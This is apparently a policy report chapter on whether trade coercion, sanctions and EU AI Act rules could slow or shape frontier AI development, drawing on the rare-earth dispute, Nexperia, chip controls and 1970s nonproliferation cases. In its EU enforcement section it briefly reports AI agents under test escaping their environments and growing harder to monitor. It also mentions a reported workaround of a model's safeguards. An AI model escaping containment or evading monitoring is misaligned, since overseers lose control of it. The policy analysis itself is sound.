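In 2025 China restricted rare earth supplies to foreign factories, and the United States, which had been raising tariffs and tightening export controls, partly backed down. This is the best recent evidence that a supplier can change a superpower's policy. Most older cases involve strong states pressing weaker ones, with mixed results. Some of the clearest successes among them are little known because the targets gave in quietly.

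### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals used in small amounts in the magnets of car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines. In 2024 China mined 60 per cent of the rare earths used in magnets and refined 91 per cent, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). Beijing had already tried a narrower measure in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The ban was widely seen as retaliation for tighter American chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

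In April 2025, after President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, China began to require a licence for exports of seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them, whatever the destination. Exporters had to tell the commerce ministry who would use the goods and for what, and the ministry could take 45 working days to answer. Beijing could use the licences to reduce supply without announcing a ban, and it learned from the applications which foreign factories depended on China most. In May, China's magnet exports were about three quarters lower than a year earlier. Carmakers had to pause production at some plants within weeks (Jackson, 2025, *US gets rare earth reprieve from China, but not rollback*). By early July, Washington had lifted new curbs on chip-design software and ethane in exchange for a promise of more magnets.

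On 9 October China went much further, adding five more rare earths to its export controls and claiming authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value, much as Washington does with American technology. It also planned to decide case by case on rare earth exports for making advanced chips, so it could in principle have held up the hardware behind American AI. Trump threatened a further 100 per cent tariff. Three weeks later he and Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. The main terms below come from the White House's account, as reported in Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes*.

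| China would | The United States would |
|---|---|
| Suspend the October controls for a year | Roll back an expansion of its curbs on Chinese companies |
| Issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite | Halve a tariff linked to fentanyl, from 20 to 10 per cent |
| End its investigations of American chip companies | Drop the threatened 100 per cent tariff and pause some others for another year |
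| Buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year for three years | Extend some existing tariff exemptions |

The White House claimed that the general licences amounted to removing the April controls, but Jackson reported that the controls appeared to remain in place, and they did. Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025) took this as a sign that Beijing wanted to keep one of its most valuable bargaining chips.

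Most of what the two sides gave up in Busan was new. The Chinese controls were three weeks old, the American rule on Chinese companies was a month old, and the 100 per cent tariff had never taken effect. So China used its leverage mainly to stop the United States from escalating, and the main chip controls stayed in place. But the United States did give up an export control in the negotiations, although its officials had long insisted that such controls were a matter of national security and not negotiable.

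This lost China sales and hurt its reputation as a supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to invest 400 million dollars in MP Materials, which owns the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price. Such projects take years, though, and China can repeat the threat in the meantime.

The truce has lasted, but its extensions are now short. On 9 November 2026, a day before it was due to expire, the two governments extended it to 10 January 2027. China has also extended its suspension, begun in November 2025, of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January, but it still forbids exports to the American military, VOA reports. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has complained that China has not fully kept its side of the bargain, and on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including one of 20 per cent on China. Short extensions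 suit Beijing quite well, because each expiry date lets it remind Washington of its dependence on Chinese supplies without stopping any shipments.

### Nexperia and the cost of retaliation

The Netherlands fared much worse in the same months. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers need in large numbers. Wingtech, a Chinese company, bought it in 2018. The United States blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, and American officials later warned the Dutch government to expect further escalation unless Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was removed, according to Jacobs in *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*.

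On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's main decisions under a 1952 emergency law, and an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang soon afterwards. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Dongguan, which packaged about 70 per cent of the company's chips. Honda had to halt production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz searched for other suppliers, as The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* describes. Nissan cut output at two factories.

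Trump and Xi settled the export ban in Busan. In November the Dutch government suspended its order as a "show of goodwill". The court's own measures remained in force, so Zhang stayed suspended and an independent administrator kept Wingtech's voting rights, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). Jacobs therefore overstates the suspension of the order in describing it as handing Nexperia back to its owner.

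Nexperia has since split in two in practice. Its Chinese units stopped following instructions from Nijmegen in October 2025 and have been lining up Chinese wafer suppliers. In August 2026 a Dongguan court froze Nexperia's shares in those units for three years, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* reports. In November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to 300 million euros, and Wingtech replied that the order has no effect there, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Wingtech has also lost access to most of its assets, and its shares fell by more than 70 per cent in the first ten and a half months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*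 (2026).

A middle power that put pressure on an AI developer could expect similar treatment. China hurt carmakers, including some outside the Netherlands, which gave other countries a reason to want the Dutch to back down. China and the United States then settled the most urgent part of the dispute without the Dutch. The Netherlands had leverage, since Chinese chip plants depend on ASML's machines and technicians, but it did not publicly threaten to withdraw them.

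The courts complicated matters further, because a government cannot easily bargain away a measure that judges have imposed. This can make a threat more credible, since the target cannot remove the measure just by pressuring a minister. But the government may also be unable to end the pressure once the target complies.

### American chip controls on China

The United States has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, when it banned sales of Nvidia's best chips and of the equipment to make similar ones. A year later it extended the ban to slightly weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. Policy has been less consistent since. In 2025 the Trump administration banned sales to China of the H20, a still weaker chip, then allowed them again within months. It now licenses sales of the more powerful H200.

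Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries, which was generally legal. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this route. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs a licence for American AI chips if it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 processors, according to TechCrunch, as cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers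 have 90 days to get a licence. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that computing for shopping and social-media recommendations is exempt.

Smuggling is harder to measure. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In a social-media post in November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. Even if the claim is true, the companies may have rented the chips legally.

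Supporters of the controls can point to how hard Chinese developers work to get around them. Companies would hardly need to rent a quarter of their computing power abroad if they had enough good chips at home. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Enforcing the new rule could also slow China down. If the country's computing power doubles every year, losing a quarter of it would undo five months of growth, and losing a third would undo seven. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called the loopholes "dangerous" and wants Congress to pass four more bills, including one on remote access, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*.

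Critics answer that after four years of controls, the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips, which were legal to sell to China until late 2023, and got more out of the chips than American rivals expected. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap again. The controls also gave Beijing a reason to fund a domestic chip industry, and they cost American companies sales in a large market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 per cent to zero.

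Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with unlimited chips, so both sides can explain the same facts. A small gap between the models is compatible with the controls having held China back, because without them the gap might have closed entirely. The controls have not kept China away from the frontier, but the most plausible reading is that they have delayed Chinese developers by months, perhaps more than a year, and made their models more expensive to train and run.

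The controls have not produced any known safety concession, and they were not designed to. Washington has never offered to lift them if Chinese developers accept outside testing or limit automated AI research. As the opening section showed, a threat works only if complying makes punishment less likely. A Chinese developer faces the same controls whatever it does about safety, so they give it no reason to change its behaviour, however much damage they do. The controls are a policy of denial, meant to make China less capable without asking it to do anything. American developers have had a lead since 2022 and have mostly used it to go faster, although some supporters argue that denial helps safety indirectly because a comfortable lead lets those developers slow down.

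The licensing system could still be useful for safety. The November rule requires data centres and chip exporters to find out who ultimately owns their customers, which is one of the checks needed to enforce safety conditions on chip supply. Washington could add such a condition to the licences. A Chinese company that wanted to rent 5,000 processors in Malaysia might then have to show an independent test report, and would get valuable computing power in return.

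### South Korea and Taiwan

The United States has had more success stopping dangerous technology when the target was an ally. In the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up work that could have led to nuclear weapons.

South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, began to doubt American protection after the Nixon administration decided in 1970 to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 US troops in the country. His government started a secret weapons programme and negotiated with France to buy a reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials found out in late 1974. Seoul resisted firmly at first, according to declassified telegrams collected in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017). In September 1975 the acting foreign minister refused to cancel the plant, saying that it was for research and that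 Japan was doing the same. A month later an American official pointed out to the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador called this "devastating" and conceded that cancellation might be necessary.

Washington had a lot to withhold. Jan Lodal and David Elliott, two White House aides, proposed telling Seoul that the plant could jeopardise an American loan for its second nuclear power station. The loan was for $249 million, according to a later memorandum in the National Security Archive. American troops mattered even more to Seoul because they protected South Korea from the North.

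But Washington also had to offer something. Park's government had signalled that it would stop in return for concessions, and it delayed its formal decision while it bargained, according to *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024). President Ford promised to keep American troops and nuclear weapons in South Korea. France and Canada also had to cooperate, or Seoul could have bought the technology elsewhere. Canada made its sale of a power reactor conditional on South Korea joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and French officials said they would accept cancellation if someone reimbursed the French supplier. South Korea ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

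Taiwan gave in faster but broke its promises. In September 1976 it agreed to stop all work related to reprocessing. Inspectors found suspicious activities in 1977 and signs of secret uranium enrichment in 1978, and each time Washington extracted a new promise from Premier Chiang Ching-kuo. Chiang complained that the Americans treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate" (Burr 2007, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*). The CIA also recruited agents inside Taiwan's nuclear institute. In January 1988 the institute's deputy director disappeared with his family while on holiday, and American officials soon found a shielded laboratory that violated the earlier agreements. Taiwan had to dismantle it and shut down its research reactor.

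Holding Taiwan to its 1976 promise took 12 years, repeated inspections and spies, even though Taiwan depended on the United States for its survival. AI developers would be harder to supervise because a training run, unlike a reactor, can be moved to another site overnight.

### How often sanctions work

The best-known count of how often sanctions succeed comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by the economist Gary Hufbauer and three co-authors. Its third edition (2007) covers 204 episodes since the First World War and classes 34 per cent as successes. It scores each case from one to four on how far the sender got what it wanted and on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplies the two scores. Nine or more counts as a success, so the lowest qualifying result is a partial concession to which sanctions contributed substantially (3 × 3). Sanctions with modest aims, such as the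 release of a prisoner, succeeded about half the time, while those that sought major policy changes succeeded in about 30 per cent of cases.

The political scientist Robert Pape thought even these figures were far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) he re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five, a success rate of about four per cent. He argued that military force had decided the outcome in 18 cases, the target had never made the concession in eight, six were not sanctions in his sense (he excluded ordinary trade disputes, for example), and three were unclear. The gap is partly due to different definitions of success. Pape counted only cases in which the target gave up a significant part of what the sender demanded and no other explanation was more credible, while Hufbauer's team also counted cases in which sanctions helped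 alongside other pressure. An outside actor who wants safer AI would probably be satisfied with sanctions that helped in this way.

Both counts contain mostly cases in which the sender imposed sanctions, which creates a selection effect. A government that expects sanctions to hurt badly will often give in when threatened or avoid the dispute altogether, so sanctions fall mainly on governments that have already decided they can bear them.

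Suppose 100 governments are considering a nuclear weapons programme and the United States credibly threatens to sanction any that starts one. Eighty depend heavily on American trade and protection, so they never start. The other 20 go ahead, the United States sanctions them all, and two stop. A researcher who looks only at imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy prevented or ended 82 of the 100 programmes.

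Nicholas Miller of Brown University argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting nuclear weapons programmes. The threat became credible in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries pursuing sensitive nuclear technology. Sanctions have since failed to stop programmes already under way, but few new ones have begun. According to Miller, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades after that. Other causes may have contributed, such as the spread of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some of the states that abstained might never have wanted a bomb. Miller replies that the states that depended most on the United States were the most likely to abstain, as his theory predicts.

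Sanctions look more effective when threats are counted. Daniel Drezner found in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003) that many disputes end before the sender imposes anything, and that targets concede more at that stage. A later dataset by Clifton Morgan, Navin Bapat and Yoshiharu Kobayashi, which covers 1,412 episodes from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that nobody carried out, also gives a more favourable picture than Pape's. But many of these episodes are trade disputes over things like fish or steel, where the target loses little by giving way. They are weak evidence of whether a government would give way on a technology it considers vital.

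There are also few cases of weaker states pressing a superpower. Arab oil producers tried in October 1973, when they stopped shipments to the United States over its support for Israel. The price of oil roughly quadrupled. The producers lifted the embargo five months later without the full Israeli withdrawal they had demanded, although the crisis did push Washington to broker a partial pullback. Britain gave in to economic pressure during the Suez crisis of 1956, but that pressure came from the United States, which blocked the emergency loans Britain needed to defend the pound until Britain agreed to withdraw its troops from Egypt.

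### Conditions that an AI slowdown would lack

South Korea, Taiwan and Britain all needed something that only the United States could provide in time. Frontier developers need chips from Taiwan and memory from South Korea just as badly, but those two governments rely on American protection and are unlikely to withhold them. China could hurt the United States by restricting rare earth exports because it did not rely on American protection and could withstand higher tariffs.

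The successful demands were also fairly narrow. Park had to cancel a contract, and Trump had to suspend a rule and lower some tariffs. A government can do these things in a day, and the other side can see that it has done them. A slowdown would require developers to hold back for years on work done inside their own buildings. Independent testing is much more like the successful demands, because it is clear whether a developer has let the testers in.

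Miller's finding supports Schelling's view that deterrence is easier than compellence. Outside actors might therefore have more success deterring developers from handing the design of new models entirely to AI than asking them to scale back their training. The same reasoning applies to countries without a frontier developer. The Gulf states, for example, depend on American chips and could be deterred from building up developers that ignore safety rules.

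Secrecy also helped, because the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan largely in private and Park and Chiang could back down without looking weak. An American president would have to slow AI development in full view of voters, investors and China.

The hardest condition to reproduce is the security guarantee. Park wanted a bomb because he feared that the Americans would leave, and Ford dealt with that fear by promising that they would stay. Washington and Beijing want advanced AI partly because each fears that the other will get there first. Only the rival can remove that fear, by slowing down too and letting the other side check that it has, so no middle power can offer either of them an equivalent guarantee.

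## Can market access and trade rules change how AI is developed?

A government without a chip factory still controls what companies may sell to its people. The European Union has gone furthest in using this power on AI, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine the developers of the most capable models. Its conditions for market access have influenced what these developers document, test and report, but there is no public evidence that they have made any developer slow down.

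### How one market's rules spread

In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect", the EU's ability to regulate companies worldwide through the sheer size of its market. The usual example is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Many multinational companies applied it outside Europe too, and many governments copied it, as Mok recounts in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?*

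A company that faces a new European rule can leave Europe, make a separate European version of its product, or follow the rule everywhere. Let *V* be its profit from Europe, *K* the cost of meeting the rule there, *E* the cost of also following it in the rest of the world, and *S* the cost of a separate European version. The rule spreads when

$$E < S \quad \text{and} \quad K + E < V.$$

Suppose a European rule on training would make a model less useful for some work, costing its developer 400 million dollars a year in sales outside Europe, while a second model for Europe alone would cost a billion. If Europe is profitable enough, the developer will train one model to the European standard and sell it everywhere. But if the rule only requires a label on AI-generated images, the developer can switch the label on for European users at almost no cost and leave it off elsewhere.

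Rules on training tend to spread further than rules on a product's features. If a developer removes dangerous biology papers from its training data, or guards the model's weights better against theft, customers everywhere benefit. Rules on testing spread only partly. A test for the European market finds faults that exist in every market, but the developer can choose where to publish the results and can set the filters that block dangerous requests differently in each country.

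*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) summarises a dispute over whether market rules can change how AI is developed. One side argues that AI companies can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full paperwork, whereas the GDPR forced companies to rebuild their data systems. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's code for AI developers apply to the model itself, so tailoring them to each market would cost too much. This reply is convincing for measures on training and security, but the first side's argument is convincing for reports.

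A developer can also launch late in Europe. Meta withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, and Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones months after American ones. If a developer's lead over rivals lasts only months, such a delay lets it avoid the rule when the rule matters most. A developer could also keep its best model in-house to speed up its own research, where rules on sales have the least effect.

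### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning they could cause large-scale harm. By default, this category includes any model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a level that frontier models passed years ago.

The developer of such a model must test it, including by attacking it as a malicious user would. The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware. The Commission's list of risks includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

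The Act says little about how to do all this, so independent experts drew up a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under its chapter on safety and security, a developer agrees to:

1. write a framework that defines in advance which risks it will not accept;
2. analyse how each new model could cause serious harm and test for it, normally with independent outside evaluators as well as its own staff;
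3. continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable;
4. give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on the model around the time of release;
5. watch how people use the model afterwards and report serious incidents, within five days in the case of a serious cybersecurity breach.

The third promise is close to a conditional pause, because a developer whose model fails has to add safeguards or stop. But developers set their own limits, and a developer in a hurry has an incentive to set loose ones.

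The Code also requires developers to assign responsibility for four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and checking independently that the system works. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the people who do these tasks must get enough money, staff, information and computing power. Safety teams need the computing power to run tests.

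In July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that they may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict proof, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. These clauses let a developer count only the danger its model adds to the danger rival models already pose. If every developer relied on them, each could cite the others' recklessness to excuse its own, so restricting them matters for the race between developers.

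OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta publicly refused on 18 July 2025, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Developers that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and prove their compliance in some other way, and the Commission has said it will check them more strictly, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*.

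### What the Commission has done so far

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own tests, order a developer to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

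The AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August. It required more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data to supply them, and asked the developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The news site Arab48 reported in October that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

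Break-ins by AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing soon became the main subject. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November the Office asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that Brussels had learned of some from the press and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

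The Commission also wants to know whether new models are becoming harder to monitor, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say it plans formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps this month or in January. The Commission has not announced any breach or fine under these rules.

The companies have a serious legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, except for tests in real-world conditions, and several lawyers think the exemption covers the break-ins. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's reply that the Act will apply once a model escapes from its test environment and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources also argue that the incidents could show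 a failure of risk assessment. The courts may have to decide. If the lawyers are right, the EU will have little control over the stage of development that a slowdown would most need to affect.

The AI Office may also be too small. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people working on general-purpose models by 2030. In November, Pour Demain and others said in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself. Without such checks, a developer that hides its violations well can escape punishment.

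### Fines, exclusion and the value of a lead

A developer with a turnover of 50 billion dollars, a fifth of it in Europe, would face a maximum fine of 1.5 billion dollars. Exclusion from the European market would cost it 10 billion dollars in annual sales, nearly seven times as much.

Suppose also that the developer expects to lose 30 per cent of its worldwide sales, or 15 billion dollars, if it falls behind its rivals for a year. By the inequality in the opening section, it will comply with a demand only if refusing would raise its expected penalty by more than the cost of complying.

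| Demand | Cost of complying | Rise in the risk of a full fine needed | Rise in the risk of exclusion needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests | $0.1bn | 7 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Holding back one model for three months | $1bn | 67 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Giving up the lead for a year | $15bn | No risk is high enough | No risk is high enough |

A plausible fine can secure testing and perhaps a short delay. Even the certainty of being excluded for a year would not persuade this developer to give up its lead. The figures also overstate what exclusion would cost the developer, because they leave out what it would save by no longer serving Europe. If serving Europe costs half of its European sales, exclusion costs it five billion and the risks in the last column double.

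Fines also lag behind growth, because the Act calculates them from the previous year's turnover. If a developer's sales have doubled since then, the maximum fine of 3 per cent is only 1.5 per cent of its current sales. A conglomerate can be fined more, because its turnover includes sales from other businesses. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had sales of roughly 400 billion dollars in 2025, much of it from advertising, so its maximum fine would be about 12 billion dollars.

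Market exclusion is most powerful when the Commission uses it against one developer at a time. The excluded company's customers would then move to its rivals, so refusing to comply would also endanger its lead. This reverses the usual argument that a developer will fall behind its rivals if it alone is careful.

Banning a single developer is also easier for Europe to bear than banning all of them. Suppose European customers pay $10 billion a year for models that are worth $40 billion to them. A ban on all of these models would cost Europe $30 billion, three times the sales that the developers would lose, so the developers would doubt that Brussels meant it. But if a rival that obeys the rules offers something worth $36 billion at the same price, banning a single developer would cost Europe only $4 billion.

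Buyers who badly need a product have little leverage over its maker. A hospital that relies on AI to read scans cannot stop using it as soon as the supplier refuses an audit. As models improve and more work depends on them, threats to ban them will become less credible unless good substitutes appear.

### Rules in other countries

Europe would have more leverage if other large markets demanded the same things. Schwab and colleagues searched 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, for rules on assessing systemic risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents.

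Sixteen of the 20 had provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22 per cent of all the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Bans were nearly four times as likely to concern the uses of AI as the capabilities of AI systems, so authorities would often have to wait for harm before acting. Almost all the bodies set up to evaluate models lacked the power to act on what they found.

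These governments can often monitor frontier developers but can seldom make them do anything, though that could change. Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding obligations for developers in the sample, and Brazil and Chile are further along in legislating than several richer countries. If several of these countries adopted the EU's tests, a developer could comply in all of them at little extra cost, while refusing would put more of its sales at risk.

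### Public purchasing and import bans

Governments can attach conditions to what they buy without passing a new law. EU public bodies spend about 14 per cent of the bloc's GDP on goods, services and works, though AI accounts for very little of this. A group of health ministries could agree to buy only models that an independent laboratory has tested.

Brookings proposes binding joint procurement by Europe, Japan and South Korea to guarantee customers for their own AI suppliers in hospitals, railways, power grids and other critical services, where trust in the supplier matters more than price. If this worked, it would help safety indirectly, because buyers with an acceptable domestic alternative could more easily refuse an American model that fails a safety test.

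EU procurement law requires a public buyer's conditions to relate to what it is buying. A ministry can therefore ask how a developer tested the model on offer, but it probably cannot require the developer to postpone its next model.

Government contracts can also be too small to sway a developer. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its limits on the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, which was small compared with its billions in other sales, and it refused even after the administration threatened to blacklist it. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A health ministry that demanded more restrictions, rather than fewer, could also find that a developer is willing to lose its business.

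National bans on AI services have worked when developers could easily meet the regulator's demands. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with an age check, clearer privacy information and a form that let people object to the use of their data for training. South Korea suspended new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in February 2025 and allowed them again in April, after the company changed its privacy policy. OpenAI offered the objection form only to people in the EU, so even a successful ban need not change what a developer does elsewhere.

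A ban on unsafely trained models would be harder to enforce. The closest precedent may be a 1989 American law against importing shrimp from countries whose fleets drowned too many sea turtles. World Trade Organization judges objected in 1998 that the United States applied the law in a discriminatory way, but accepted a revised version in 2001. Shrimp look the same however they are caught, so American officials had to certify fishing practices abroad. A government that banned unsafely trained AI would likewise need inspectors inside data centres, or at least evidence from someone who had been there.

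Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, pose another problem. A government can stop cloud companies from offering such a model, but it cannot recall the copies people already have.

### American retaliation

The Trump administration treats European digital rules as an attack on American companies. In August 2025 Trump threatened countries that tax or regulate American technology companies with substantial new tariffs and limits on chip exports. That December his trade representative named European firms, including Mistral, that could face restrictions in the United States. A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the country, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor Americans. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the EU's rules for online platforms. Officials who enforce the AI Act now have to consider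 that they could be barred too.

Such threats have sometimes worked. In June 2025 Canada abandoned its tax on digital services two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has resisted more. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a fine on Google for a few days, reportedly because its trade commissioner objected, but then fined the company 2.95 billion euros. The EU has also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, but European companies had wanted that delay too, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

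The EU's main defence on paper is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law in force since December 2023. It applies when another country uses trade or investment to make the EU or a member state change a policy. The Commission investigates for about four months, and the member states then have eight to ten weeks to decide by qualified majority whether there is coercion. If talks fail, the EU can respond with tariffs, exclusion from public contracts, and limits on services, investment or intellectual property. No single government has a veto, so to block a decision Washington would have to win over at least four governments that together represent more than 35 per cent of the EU's population.

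But the process can take more than six months, about as long as a generation of AI models lasts. The EU had never used it when Trump threatened tariffs over Greenland in January 2026, and he withdrew the threat before the member states had to decide whether to do so. If they do use it, restrictions on American AI services would be an obvious choice, and European customers would bear part of the cost.

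### The June cut-off

The US government can close foreign markets to American developers faster than any foreign regulator can. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US directive to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

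The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed the danger was a way around Fable's safeguards, in which a user asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that other models could find the same flaws. It also argued that the government's standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to all developers, since none can yet prevent every such workaround.

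The US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). Lutnick set conditions, which Anthropic accepted, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. DW reported that the government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

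The threat of lost sales led Anthropic to accept US government conditions within 18 days. But the government had closed the whole world market to the company's two strongest models, which no foreign regulator can do. It also acted without a clear public standard, so other developers could learn little about what to do differently.

The episode was a warning for Europeans. GlobalCapital's *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* concluded that countries dependent on American models will have to accept Washington's decisions unless they find their own leverage. The Anti-Coercion Instrument would probably not have helped, because the June order did not require Europe to change anything.

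Around the time the controls ended, the Commission was asking Anthropic for access to Mythos for cyber defence, while a spokesperson said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation" (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*). Both positions are reasonable, but a regulator will hesitate to ban a developer's best model if it needs that model for its own security.

### Has the time for regulating from outside passed?

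In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that foreign rules work best while few people are paying attention. Officials can then settle the details quietly, and companies have already adapted to the rules by the time politicians notice. The GDPR succeeded this way, but AI is now among the most prominent issues in world politics. Any developer that finds a European demand too burdensome can ask the US government for help, and even a Democratic administration would not welcome foreign control of American AI. Leicht adds that trying to impose foreign rules harms safety advocates in the United States, where opponents accuse them of importing European regulation. He has similar doubts about coalitions of middle powers.

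Leicht grants that the Code's safety chapter is an effective way to carry out the Act, but he is predicting what will happen once enforcement hurts. The best reply is that developers have complied so far, even while Washington was openly hostile to European rules. Most leading American developers signed the Code. In July 2026 OpenAI explained how its safety work fits the Code's requirements, as Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also reported incidents to Brussels and answered its first round of questions.

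This shows that developers will accept duties that are easy for them to meet. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so they were already doing part of what it requires. No developer is known to have retrained a model or postponed a worldwide release because of the Act.

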